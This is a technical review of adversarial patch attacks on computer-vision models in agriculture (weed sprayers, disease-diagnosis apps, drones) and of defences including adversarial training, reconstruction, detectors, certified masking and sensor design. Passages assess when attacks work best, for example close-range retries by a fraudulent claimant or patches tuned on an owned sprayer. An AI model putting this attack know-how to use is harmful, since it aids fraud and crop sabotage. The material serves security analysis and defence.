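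The drawings also did not reliably predict which types of sign would be easiest to attack, so halving the older results would not correct them. Light made the biggest difference. Leaving out the matching of brightness and contrast raised the success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

The realistic success rates may still be too high for printed stickers. The software adjusts only overall brightness and contrast, so it does not reproduce glare, uneven shadow or the difference between a coloured lamp and a computed change of colour. The attackers also knew the model they were attacking. But they computed each patch from only 50 photographs, and using more might have made the patches stronger.

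### Drones that follow people

The most successful recent trial, described in the 2026 conference paper *FlyTrap* by Xie, Fakih and colleagues, used a patterned umbrella to attack drones that follow a person automatically. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and flies so that the box stays the same size. The umbrella makes the tracking software draw the box around a small part of the pattern instead, so the drone flies closer, as if the person had moved away.

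In the white-box trials, the team started a drone 6 to 12 m from the umbrella and moved it closer by hand along the ground until the tracking box returned to its original size. With the best patterns, the drone ended up within half a metre of the umbrella every time. The team had computed the patterns from videos of the same person in the same place.

They then tested three commercial drones in ten flights each, without access to the drones' software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. It came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which follow from only about 2 m, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Ten flights per drone leave a lot of uncertainty. Six crashes, for example, are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

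All these flights used the one umbrella design that worked on all three drones, while the others failed, so the success rate is higher than an attacker should expect from an untested pattern. The umbrella's pattern also looks roughly like a standing person, so the tracker may partly have been following a picture of a smaller person. In digital white-box tests, an umbrella with a picture matching the tracked person scored 36% on the team's measure, compared with 54% for the computed patterns, so a picture alone produced much of the effect. The same problem arises with a patch that looks like a weed and makes a sprayer fire.

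Evidence on robot arms is more limited. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed one patch against vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Their abstract reports that the patch worked across several models, in simulation and in "physical executions", but gives no success rate for the physical runs, so this result is weaker evidence than a trial with a stated number of attempts.

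### Why an average would be meaningless

It would be convenient to combine these results into one success rate for printed patches. But the numbers measure different things.

| Trial | What the result measures | Attacker's access | Printed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Average objectness removed | White-box | 25–80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Frames in which the patch worked as intended | White-box and black-box | None |
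| Wang and colleagues | Drives on which the car didn't show the sign | Black-box | 6.67% |
| Xie and colleagues | Flights in which the drone crashed | Black-box | 0%, 60% and 80% |

Even for a single attack, the success rate depends on which views the researchers include. Wang and colleagues printed the RP2 patch, photographed it outdoors and recorded how often it hid a stop sign from the detector it was computed for. It worked in nearly all frames from 20 to 30 m, but in only 10% of those from 5 to 10 m. The average over the whole 30 m is 57%, but it rises to 88% if only frames from beyond 15 m are counted and falls to 25% if only the closer ones are.

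The share of frames also differs from the share of signs a car would miss, because a car that stores earlier detections misses a sign only if the attack succeeds on every stretch of road. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the share of signs missed by multiplying the success rates over successive stretches. RP2 succeeded in 57% of frames but an estimated 6.6% of encounters. For SIB, another of the attacks, the figures were 87% and 45%. These estimates treat each stretch as independent, so they are less certain than the results of the 90 drives.

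Creating a false sign is much easier than hiding a real one, because the car only has to detect it once. When Wang and colleagues tried SIB on six detectors it wasn't computed for, they estimated a success rate of 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for making one appear.

Knowing the model mattered more for SIB than for RP2. SIB hid the sign in 87% of frames on the detector it was designed against and in 39% on the other six, while RP2's rates were 57% and 43%. White-box rates are useful to a manufacturer who wants to know the worst case, but they reveal little about what an attacker without access to the model could achieve.

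### Five photographs of one weed

Suppose a sprayer photographs each weed five times and sprays if the detector finds the weed in at least three frames. If a patch makes the detector miss the weed in 60% of frames, and misses are independent between frames, about 68% of weeds escape.

If the frames fail independently, the chance that at least three of the five fail is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

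so 68% of the weeds escape. If the five frames of each weed are so alike that they all fail or all succeed together, the vote changes nothing and 60% escape. Other patterns can move the result much further.

| How the failed frames are spread | Weeds that escape |
|---|---|
| Exactly three of the five frames fail for every weed | 100% |
| Each frame fails independently | 68% |
| All five frames of a weed fail or succeed together | 60% |
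| All five fail for a third of the weeds, and two fail for each of the rest | 33% |

A patch that works in 60% of frames can let anywhere from a third of the weeds to all of them escape. If the frames are independent, the vote favours the more frequent outcome, so a patch that worked in only 40% of frames would let 32% of the weeds escape. If a single detection were enough to open the nozzle, only 8% would escape even if the patch worked in 60% of frames.

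Real frames of a weed under a boom are probably closer to identical, so a patch that fools the model in the first frame will often fool it in all five.

This similarity also makes large frame counts misleading. The 5,783 patched frames from the street and car park come from less than four minutes of video of three cars. For estimating how often a patch would work on a new car, the effective sample size is closer to three than to 5,783. A weed trial should report how many separate plants escaped detection, as well as the number of frames in which detection failed.

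### From car roofs to leaves

Size is one reason to doubt that these results carry over to plants. The sheet on the car roofs covered 1 m², and the small sticker in the REAP tests would cover about 9% of a 36-inch stop sign. A sticker covering the same share of a round weed 10 cm across would be less than 3 cm wide. To match the coverage of the two large stickers, which succeeded more than 80% of the time, a sticker would have to be more than 5 cm wide and would hide much of the plant.

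Signs and car roofs are also stiff, and an open umbrella is held taut, whereas leaves bend and can blow across a sticker. In a crop, the detector has to distinguish weeds from similar green shapes, so its confidence may already be lower than that of a car detector on bare tarmac. That could help the attacker, because the patch would have less confidence to remove, but the surrounding plants could also mask the patch's pattern. None of the trials shows which effect is stronger.

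Du and colleagues had access to the model and computed each patch from at least 500 photographs of the place where they used it, taken from the right height. A vandal could photograph a field from roughly the height of a sprayer boom, but wouldn't have the model.

Farm cameras work at short range, which favours an attacker. Hartnett and colleagues' patches failed in the desert, but when they later photographed some of the prints close up with a phone, the detector reported many false objects on them. A sprayer's camera is about a metre from the ground, a phone may be only 20 cm from a leaf, and crop drones can fly low. With the same camera and lens, a 10 cm sticker seen from 5 m spans as many pixels as the long side of the car-roof sheet did from 60 m.

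A phone app also makes its diagnosis from one photograph, so there may be no vote across images to overcome. Favourable views distort published success rates, but they are the relevant ones for a fraudulent claimant, who chooses the view. If a patch worked in 20% of photographs and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Repeated photographs of the same leaf are not fully independent, but the claimant can vary them by changing the angle and the light.

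Developers often start from the same public networks, which also helps attackers. The commercial results show that a pattern computed on a public model can work on a product whose internals the attacker has never seen. Lu and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one robot model's internal representations of images from another model's representations of the same images. Two weed models retrained from the same network might be at least as similar, but nobody has measured this, and the 28 failed combinations on commercial cars are a reason not to assume it.

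The car trial suggests that attacks transfer inconsistently between products but reliably within one. The two attacks that worked on a car worked on all three drives. If a manufacturer installs the same model in every sprayer, a patch that fools one machine may fool the whole product line until the next software update. A competitor who owns a sprayer could try dozens of patterns and keep the best, as Xie and colleagues did with their umbrellas, while a vandal without one would have to use untested patches.

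The evidence applies best to a claimant with a phone, who works at close range and can retry. It applies less well to a sprayer. If a single detection opens the nozzle, causing a false weed detection would be easier than hiding a real weed. Hiding weeds across a field with printed stickers looks hardest, since each sticker would have to work on a different plant under varying light and camera angles.

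## Defences in the model and the image software

Nobody appears to have tested a defence against adversarial patches on a plant disease or weed model. Studies of plant models test defences against faint whole-image perturbations, and studies of patch defences use everyday photographs or pictures of vehicles. The defences tested on plant models probably work less well than reported, because the tests rarely use attacks that take the defence into account.

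### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. For each batch of photographs, the software computes a perturbation against the current version of the model, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered photographs correctly:

minimise over θ: E[max J(θ, x + δ, y)], where no entry of δ is larger than ε

The inner maximum is an attack such as PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, averaged over the photographs.

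Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. Suppose a model can recognise a weed by a faint leaf texture, which gives the right answer in 95% of photographs, or by the outline of the leaf, which gives it in 85%. Ordinary training favours the texture. An attacker can mislead the model by changing the texture invisibly but can't change the outline, so adversarial training pushes the model towards the outline. The model then makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs and far fewer on attacked ones.

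In Deng's study of a ResNet-50 network that recognises ten classes of weed, adversarial training raised accuracy on perturbed images from 0.05% to 68.54% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 92.86% to 82.49%. The error rate on unperturbed images therefore more than doubled, from about 7% to 17.5%.

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many images are attacked. If an attacker alters a share q of them, the training adds 68.49 points on those images and subtracts 10.37 points on the rest. The gain and loss balance when 68.49q = 10.37(1 − q), which gives a q of about 13%. The twenty patches in the one-hectare example affected 0.2% of the images, so that grower would lose far more from the training than from the attack. An insurer that accepts photographs from claimants could face a higher share, since a fraudulent claimant may alter every image they send.

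Other plant studies provide weaker evidence. *Enhancing detection of common bean diseases* trained its model on 100,000 images, some of them altered with FGSM, which was chosen because it needs little computation. In a comparison of plant defences, Bappi and colleagues list what appears to be the same model at over 99% accuracy under FGSM with ε from 0.01 to 0.05. But a model trained on a one-step attack can learn to distort its gradient close to the original image, which misdirects FGSM's single step, while an attack that takes several steps may still succeed. The same comparison includes a ResNet-50 with about 94.7% accuracy on clean images and 83.5% under the basic iterative method, which is more convincing because that attack takes many steps.

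*Enhancing Tea Leaf Disease Recognition with Attention Mechanisms and Grad-CAM Visualization* (2025) also used FGSM training, on 5,278 photographs in seven classes. The team froze all but the last convolutional layer of two public networks, so the training couldn't repair any weakness in the frozen layers.

*CottonLeafVision* (2026) reports validation accuracy between 98.3% and 99.1% for a cotton disease model at seven values of ε from 0 to 0.2, and concludes that the model is resilient. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.2 is 51 of 255 brightness steps, which would visibly damage a photograph. Yet accuracy was lowest with no perturbation and joint highest at 0.2. The team most likely altered the training images and measured accuracy on unaltered ones. If so, the table shows that the training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, but it doesn't show how accurate the model is under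 attack.

### Why resistance to faint changes may not stop a patch

Training against faint perturbations prepares a model for small changes to every pixel, but a patch makes very large changes to a few pixels. A linear model, which has a weight for each of the 150,528 colour values in an image, illustrates the difference. The table shows how far an attacker could move the score of two such models, either by changing every value by 8/255 or by changing the 768 values in a 16 by 16 patch from one extreme to the other.

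| Weights in the model | Faint changes everywhere | One patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 on every value | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 on 768 values under the patch, zero elsewhere | 0.24 | 7.68 |

The second model resists faint changes across the whole image about twice as well as the first, but a patch in the right place moves its score a hundred times as far. A developer who tested only whole-image changes would wrongly choose the second model. Real networks are more complicated, but Fu and colleagues' results with an adversarially trained transformer suggest the same pattern.

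Developers can train the model on patched images. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) describes an earlier method, Vax-a-Net, which uses a generative network to produce effective patches and trains the model to resist them. Using a generator avoids a lot of computation. The cassava attack took 200 rounds per photograph, so computing a new patch for each of the 17,117 training photographs would take about 3.4 million rounds for every pass through the collection. Nobody seems to have tried this training on plants, with or without a generator, and a model trained on one size or style of patch may still fail on another.

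### Rebuilding the image

A reconstruction defence passes the photograph through a second network before classification, which is meant to redraw the leaf without the perturbation. Bappi and colleagues use a masked autoencoder, which cuts an image into squares, blanks out some at random and learns to fill them in from the rest. Its convolutional layers work at three scales, for the edges of lesions, the boundaries of spots, and large dead areas or the shape of the leaf. The team trained it separately from the classifier to minimise the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

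Squared error encourages blurring. If a missing pixel is equally likely to be brown, with a green value of 0.2, or healthy, with a green value of 0.6, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.4, which matches neither. This can make small lesions fade. The team saw this problem in its earlier single-scale version and designed the three scales to reduce it.

Reconstruction raised accuracy on the mixture of attacked and otherwise damaged photographs from 65.22% to 85.64%. The results for the three attacks taken separately are lower:

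| Attack | Accuracy after reconstruction |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.27% |
| PGD | 69.56% |
| AutoAttack | 71.12% |

All three are below the combined figure of 85.64%, so the fog, blur and other ordinary damage must have raised it. The three average 74.98%, which better summarises how the defence performed against attacks.

Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is odd. AutoAttack runs four attacks, including two improved versions of PGD, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. With the same perturbation limit, accuracy under AutoAttack should therefore be no higher than under plain PGD, apart from small random differences. The paper gives a limit of 8/255 for FGSM and PGD but doesn't state one for AutoAttack, so a smaller limit for AutoAttack might explain the result.

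A more worrying explanation is that the team computed the attacks on the classifier alone. The paper describes altering the test images first and reconstructing them afterwards, and never mentions computing an attack through the reconstruction network. The figures would then measure how much of a perturbation survives a processing step the attacker didn't know about. An attack that is stronger against the bare classifier wouldn't necessarily survive that step better, which would explain the strange ranking. Accuracy could be much lower against an attacker who did know about the step.

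The effect on clean accuracy is also unclear. Bappi and colleagues write that their method retains 98.98%, but their results table lists that figure for the classifier without reconstruction. A farmer would want to know how often reconstruction removes the lesions from an image of an unattacked leaf.

Their comparison with other defences for plant-image models doesn't support the claim that their defence is substantially more robust. It includes a denoising network that kept 89.7% to 92.0% accuracy under PGD with ε up to 0.1, about three times their limit. The studies used different models and probably ran the attacks differently, so the denoiser may not be more robust than their defence.

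None of these tests included a patch. An autoencoder that accurately reproduces the visible parts of a leaf will probably reproduce a sticker just as accurately, unless the random blanking covers it.

### Spotting an attacked image

Detectors of attacked images try to flag suspicious inputs without changing the model. Luo and colleagues compared four kinds on the apple-leaf photographs, using perturbations of 1/255. All four examine what happens inside the disease model rather than the pixels.

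The density method assumes that an attacked image ends up in an unusual place among the model's internal representations. It compares the image x with the training images xᵢ of the class that the model chose:

density = average of exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖² / σ²)

The distances are between lists of numbers from a late layer of the network, and σ was 1.2. A training image at a distance of 1 contributes 0.50 to the average, while one at a distance of 3 contributes 0.002. If an altered photograph of a healthy leaf gets the label "scab" but lies far from the real scab photographs, its density is very low.

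Luo and colleagues combined density with uncertainty, which they measured by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much its answer varied. The table gives the range of scores across four networks and four attacks, for models that only distinguish healthy from diseased leaves. Half the test images were altered, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | What it examines | Score |
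|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | Distance from the training images, and how stable the answer is | 0.998–1.000 |
| Local dimensionality | How the distances to the nearest other images are spread | 0.571–0.807 |
| Activations | The pattern of outputs in a late layer | 0.732–0.962 |
| Rounded activations | The same pattern, reduced to a few levels | 0.737–0.984 |

The first detector also scored at least 0.987 on models that identify the disease. Local dimensionality did worst here, although it had beaten density and uncertainty in earlier work on three standard image collections. A defence developed on everyday pictures may therefore not work on leaves.

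A detector's score also depended on the attack used to train it. For VGG-16, a density and uncertainty detector trained on the basic iterative method scored 0.85 against FGSM and 0.62 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner images had perfect scores against the other attacks in nearly every case.

The test set contained about 317 unaltered photographs, so even if the detector made no mistakes on them, its true false-alarm rate could be close to 1%. At that rate, a sprayer that takes 10,000 images per hectare might raise nearly 100 false alarms per hectare, compared with at most 20 correct ones in the example with twenty patches.

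Kumar and Agarwal built detectors for patches rather than faint perturbations. They pasted ten ready-made patches into everyday photographs, extracted features with a standard network and trained simple classifiers to separate patched images from clean ones. The best detector was about 99% accurate when tested on the patch it was trained on, but the best average accuracy on the other nine patches was 80% on one image collection and 77% on the other. Adding random noise to the images lowered accuracy by another five or six percentage points. They warn that the 99% figure can give "a false sense of security", since nobody can know in advance which patch an attacker will use.

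If a detector were right 80% of the time on both clean and patched images, it would catch 16 of the 20 patches in the hectare and raise about 2,000 false alarms. It would be much more useful to an insurer that receives a few hundred photographs, because a person could check the flagged ones.

### Finding the patch and painting it out

Some defences are designed to find and remove the patch so that the model can keep working. The methods in Kumar and Agarwal's review include segmenting the patch, setting its pixels to zero, and searching for areas of unusually high entropy, where pixels are hard to predict from one another. A computed patch often stands out on everyday objects, but a leaf with rust or gravel between crop rows may have entropy just as high.

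Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, designed a patch defence for drones. They pasted textures from a public collection over parts of each vehicle in aerial photographs, then trained a small autoencoder to restore the vehicle underneath. They used no computed adversarial patches in training, and the autoencoder needed no information about the detector it protected.

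The team tested it digitally with seven detectors, using patches that covered a fifth of the box around each vehicle. The attack success rate measures the loss of correctly detected vehicles.

| What was on the vehicle | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey square | 53% | about 46% |
| Random pattern | 55% | about 43% |
| Computed patch | 84% | 59% |

The paper gives the improvement for the first two rows only as relative reductions of about 13% and 21%, so the defended figures in those rows are calculated from these percentages. The defence removed much of the computed patch's advantage over an ordinary covering. But the patch still did more damage with the defence in place than a grey square did without it, so a drone with this protection would remain easy to fool.

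Pathak and colleagues also placed printed patches on 1:50 scale toy cars and photographed the cars from 1 to 6 feet above. They show an example in which the defence made a hidden car detectable again, but they report neither a success rate nor a test against an adaptive attack. They acknowledge that patterns unlike the training textures are likely to escape the defence.

The method would be harder to apply to disease detection. A network can reasonably fill in the part of a car beneath a sticker because cars have predictable shapes. The part of a leaf beneath a sticker might be healthy or diseased, so anything the network filled in would be fabricated evidence for the diagnosis. The network might also erase real symptoms, because a blotchy area on a leaf can look like a pasted-on texture.

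*STRAP-ViT* (2026) defends transformers by finding squares of the image with unusual internal representations and applying random transformations to them. It suits the cassava attack in one respect, because each of that attack's patches filled exactly one square. It has been tested on everyday photographs but not on crops, where an isolated lesion might also look unusual.

Khanal, Faid and Narayan say in *Filtered-ViT* that most existing defences assume a single patch and fail when there are more. Their transformer includes a form of median filter. An ordinary median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, so in a row with values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, it changes the 0.1 to 0.6. This removes specks of adversarial noise, but it would also remove specks of disease. Their filter adapts to the part of the image it is working on, which might spare some lesions,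 but only a test on leaves could establish that.

### A guarantee by masking

Certified defences come with a proof that, for some images, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer. *PatchCleanser* does this by covering parts of the image and checking whether the answer changes. It works with any classifier and requires an upper limit on the patch's size, but not its location or appearance.

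The defender starts by choosing a set of masks such that any permitted patch fits completely under at least one of them. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the rule for the width of each mask:

m = p + s − 1

Here p is the largest patch width and s is the distance between neighbouring masks. For a 224-pixel image and a 16-pixel patch like the ones in the cassava study, masks 35 pixels apart must each be 16 + 35 − 1 = 50 pixels wide. Covering every possible patch location takes 36 masks, six across and six down, and each hides 5% of the image.

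The software classifies a photograph as follows:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn and records the model's answers.
2. If all the answers agree, it outputs that label.
3. If some disagree with the majority, it takes each dissenting mask, leaves it in place and adds every mask in the set as a second one.
4. If a dissenting mask gives the same label with every possible second mask, the software outputs that label. If no dissenter passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

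To check whether the guarantee covers a particular photograph, the developer takes an unattacked copy with a known label, such as "mosaic", and runs the model on it under all 36 single masks and all 630 pairs of masks. If the output is "mosaic" every time, no single patch of up to 16 by 16 pixels can change the final classification.

The final prediction is correct wherever the attacker puts the patch, because one of the masks covers it completely. With that mask in place, the attacked photograph is identical to the masked clean one, so the model predicts "mosaic". If all 36 predictions agree, they must therefore be "mosaic". If another mask leaves the patch visible and the model predicts "healthy", the software adds the mask that covers the patch in the second round. The model then predicts "mosaic", so "healthy" fails the test. If "mosaic" is the minority prediction, the mask that covers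 the patch gives "mosaic" with every second mask and passes.

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test images that have this guarantee. This share is a lower limit on accuracy under any patch attack of the permitted size, including attacks not yet invented. The check requires the correct label and an unattacked photograph. A farmer with a new photograph has neither, so they can know only what share of similar photographs had the guarantee.

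### When the mask hides the only lesion

Suppose a leaf is green except for one small lesion of bacterial blight. The lesion is still visible under 35 of the 36 masks, and the model labels those copies "blight". The remaining mask covers the lesion, and the model labels that copy "healthy". The photograph can't be certified because this one label is wrong.

The software's final answer is also wrong, even without an attacker. The model's prediction with the lesion masked differs from its predictions with other areas masked, so the software checks it by adding a second mask. Because the lesion is already covered, the model predicts "healthy" wherever the second mask goes. The software accepts that prediction and reports the leaf as healthy to the farmer.

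The masks in this example can completely hide any lesion up to 16 pixels wide, and some larger ones. Under a sprayer with a 1 m view, 16 pixels cover 7 cm, which is wider than many weed seedlings. A defence meant to stop a patch from creating a false weed could therefore also stop the machine from spraying a lone real weed.

No choice of masks can avoid this conflict, because a sticker could carry an exact picture of a lesion. A photograph of a healthy leaf with that sticker would be identical to a photograph of a diseased leaf, so a defence that guarantees the answer "healthy" for the first must give the same answer for the second. Any such guarantee means ignoring evidence that fits within the area of a patch. The defence could raise an alarm instead of choosing a label when the masks disagree, but then it would raise one for many real lesions.

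Masking should affect the detection of mosaic disease less, because the disease discolours large parts of a leaf and most of the symptoms would remain visible. Nobody has measured certified accuracy on any of the cassava diseases. Before using the method, a developer would need to report results by disease and lesion size, because a model with good average results could still miss every early infection.

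The guarantee also holds only up to the stated size and number of patches. A sticker on the lens can affect most of the picture. The strongest cassava attack used four patches, and there are 58,905 ways to choose four of the 36 masks, all of which would need checking even before a second round. Four masks would also hide up to a fifth of the image.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the idea to classifiers that can give an image several labels, which would suit a leaf with two diseases. *CertMask* (2025) extends it by trying to cover all possible patch positions with an optimal set of masks.

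### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Any defence without a proof should be tested with an adaptive attack. The tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and takes it into account when computing the attack. If the defence rebuilds the image, the attack has to allow for that. If it flags unusual inputs, the attack has to fool the model without being flagged. If it changes the image at random, the attack has to work on average over those changes, much as a printed patch has to work over many views.

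This assumption is plausible for farm equipment, because a competitor can buy the sprayer and researchers publish most defences in full. Luo and colleagues say they turned to detection because later research showed that several earlier defences failed partly or completely. However, they report no attack designed to evade their own detectors, so their near-perfect scores apply only to an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists.

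Kumar and Agarwal's results show that a test without an adaptive attack can be misleading. They used ten patches that earlier work had computed on three convolutional networks. The patches reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 from 78% to 46%, but that of ViT-B/16, a transformer, only from 85% to 83%. Switching to a transformer would not solve the problem, however, because Fu and colleagues computed an attack specifically for transformers that made a small one almost useless by altering only one square.

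*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) is one of the few relevant studies to include adaptive attacks. It adds a layer to a YOLOv5 detector to find both patches and the objects beneath them. It reports fewer successful attacks in a drone simulator, where the patches varied in size, position and angle. The test simulated physical conditions but included no printed patches or plants.

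Simple checks can reveal a faulty test even without an adaptive attack. Accuracy should fall as the permitted perturbation grows, and approach zero when the attacker can change the image completely. Attacks that take many steps should reduce accuracy at least as much as those that take one. The cotton study fails the first check, and the ranking of PGD and AutoAttack in Bappi and colleagues' results may also indicate a faulty test.

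### What a phone or a sprayer could run

Computing time matters most on a sprayer, which has to process each image before the nozzle passes the weed. The table shows the evidence for each method and the computation it adds per image.

| Defence | Tested on plants | Tested against patches | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes, with faint perturbations | Yes, on ImageNet | None |
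| Reconstruction by Bappi and colleagues | Yes, with faint perturbations | No | One pass through a second network |
| Density and uncertainty detector | Yes, with faint perturbations | No | Comparison with stored images and repeated runs of the model |
| Patch removal by Pathak and colleagues | No | Yes, on vehicles | About 4% more time |
| Certified masking | No | Yes, by proof | At least 36 runs of the model in the example above |

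Adversarial training is the easiest defence to install because it doesn't make the finished model larger or slower. However, the developer needs much more computing time to train the model, and the farmer gets a less accurate one.

The drone defence has about 1.2 million parameters, while the detectors it protected had between 7 and 21 million. It would probably fit on the computer of a sprayer or a crop drone. It would be harder to run on the simplest field devices, since some weed classifiers have fewer than half a million parameters so that they can run on a microcontroller.

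Certified masking is too slow for most sprayers. A machine that classifies 60 images a second would have to run its model at least 2,160 times a second, and more whenever the masks disagreed. A phone app has only one photograph to classify. If each run takes 50 milliseconds, the first round takes 1.8 seconds, which a user would tolerate. An insurer checking photographs on a server could also easily use it.

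The speed of a defence matters less if the model can leave a plant unidentified, but the machine then needs a rule for what to do with that plant. *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) is related to this option.

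## Defences in the machine and its operation

Sprayer manufacturers fit hoods, lamps and extra cameras to keep the machines accurate in dust and changing light. Neither the manufacturers' pages nor the AutoWeed trials report a test with an adversarial patch. We can therefore only infer how this equipment would affect a patch, but some of it would probably help the attacker.

### Controlling the light

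The ARA, a sprayer from the Swiss company Ecorobotix, blocks out almost all daylight. The Western Producer reports that three large canopies shield its six sensors, because standardised light makes leaf readings much more accurate. Ecorobotix (2023) says the machine works as well at night as during the day.

John Deere's 2021 See & Spray Select relied on daylight, and the company advised against using it within 30 minutes of dawn or dusk, according to Sprayers101's *John Deere See & Spray Select*. John Deere's *See & Spray Select* now describes a light above every camera for night work.

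AutoWeed has only a small sun shade. In one trial, the spraying vehicle's shadow fell across the camera's view and left some images too dark. The machine hit 89% of the weeds in that trial, its lowest result, compared with 97% for spraying the whole field. Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues think the dark images may have contributed.

A hood also removes the glare, hard shadows and clipping that can ruin a printed patch, so the attacker has to prepare for only one kind of light. A competitor who owned an ARA could photograph test prints under its canopies and correct the colours until the patch worked. The hood could still protect against less informed attackers, such as a vandal who had never seen the lamps, because the lamps might shift the patch's colours.

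Lamps that changed colour would be harder for an attacker to prepare for. If a strobe flashed white and blue in alternate frames, one pattern would have to work under both colours, and coloured light disabled the printed patch that Schack and colleagues tested. The machine's maker would also have to train the weed model on both colours. A strobe also allows very short exposures, but these keep the patch as sharp as the weed.

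### More frames and more cameras

AutoWeed's computer can classify 45.7 images a second. At 8 km/h, the machine moves just under 5 cm between images, so if a tile covers 80 cm of ground along the row, the same weed appears in about 16 images. Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues say that these repeated views make the hit rate in the field higher than the model's accuracy on single images.

Taking repeated images helps against errors that affect only some frames, such as those caused by a leaf briefly covering the weed. It helps less against a patch beside the weed, because the patch moves across the picture with the weed and looks much the same in all 16 images.

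A machine with several cameras may still view each plant with only one. Ecorobotix's *ARA 620 UHP Sprayer* lists six camera modules for a spraying width of 6.2 m, so each probably covers its own strip about a metre wide. A sticker on one lens would then affect only that strip, but this layout doesn't protect against a patch on the ground.

Two cameras that viewed the same ground from different angles would be more useful. The 2021 John Deere camera views the ground about 1.5 m ahead of the boom. From a height of 1 m, its viewing angle is 56° from vertical, so a patch lying flat on the soil appears only 55% as long as it is. An attacker could stretch the printed patch to compensate, but it would appear too long in images from a camera pointing straight down.

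### Near-infrared and depth

Living leaves absorb most red light and reflect roughly half of the near-infrared, which lies just beyond the red that people can see. A common index compares the two:

index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

The table uses made-up but plausible reflectances.

| Surface | Red | Near-infrared | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living leaf | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
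| Green print containing carbon black | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Green print made only with coloured dyes | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| White paper | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Carbon black absorbs near-infrared, so a print that contains it would stand out among leaves. Many coloured dyes let near-infrared through to the paper, which reflects it, so a green print without black ink might pass for a leaf. White or red areas in the pattern would still distinguish it from one. Anyone with an infrared camera could check this in an afternoon by photographing prints from several printers next to a living leaf.

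Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues say that WeedSeeker and similar sensors detect near-infrared light that plants emit during photosynthesis. Ordinary ink doesn't emit that light, so a sensor that measured emission would be harder to fool than one that measured reflection.

A simple infrared index can show that a plant is alive, but not whether it is a weed. Checking the index could stop the sprayer from opening a nozzle over a picture of a weed. It would help less when a patch makes the model mistake a real weed beside it for crop, since weeds and crops are both living plants.

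Depth sensing is also an incomplete defence. The ARA's camera modules combine 3D and colour cameras, and a 3D camera could in principle detect a printed sheet by its flatness. But the machine treats weeds as small as 4 by 4 mm, which barely rise above the soil, and a rule that ignored flat objects would miss them. Ecorobotix says that the cameras provide a uniform image for analysis and doesn't claim that they reject flat objects.

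### A guarantee for weeds

Conformal prediction expresses a model's uncertainty as a set of labels, such as "weed or corn", that contains the correct label with a chosen probability. *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* applies this method to 510,600 images from 21 farms in France and other European countries. Agronomists labelled the images as weed, bare background or one of four crops.

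The method needs a calibration set, a group of labelled images that the developer keeps out of training. For a guarantee of 90% on weeds, the simplest version works like this:

1. Run the model on every calibration image of a weed and record the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to "weed".
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these scores don't exceed. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new image, keep "weed" in the set if its score is at most 0.85, which means that p is at least 0.15.
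4. Do the same for every other label, with a separate threshold for each.

If the model gives a new image 60% for corn, 25% for weed and 15% for background, "weed" stays in the set even though corn is more likely. The team's preferred score adds a penalty when other labels rank higher.

The guarantee is that P("weed" is in the set | the image shows a weed) ≥ 0.90. It requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. With 99 calibration weeds and one new weed, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. If the threshold is the 90th lowest calibration score, the new score falls at or below it 90% of the time. The guarantee holds on average over images, not for each particular weed.

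The team compared three rules for opening the nozzle. In the first test, calibration and test images came from the same farms, and 29% of the images showed weeds.

| The nozzle opens if | Weeds sprayed | Share of sprayed images that show weeds |
|---|---|---|
| "Weed" is in the set | 90% | 63% |
| "Weed" is the top label in the set | 76% | 75% |
| "Weed" is the only label in the set | 70% | 83% |

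Only the most lenient rule carries the guarantee. Without conformal prediction, the same network found 82% of the weeds.

The second test used ten collections from newly observed farms, without retraining or recalibration. The set contained "weed" for 90% of the weed images on average, but the figure ranged from 78% to 94% and was below 90% on three farms. The most lenient rule sprayed about half the area overall. On one farm, it sprayed 69% of the area, although only 24% of the images showed weeds.

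According to the paper, the guarantee still holds on average across new farms. The measured average supports this for these ten farms, but the proof doesn't cover farms whose images differ from the calibration set. The team also assumed that the camera captures each plant once and that spray never drifts, and it did not run a field test.

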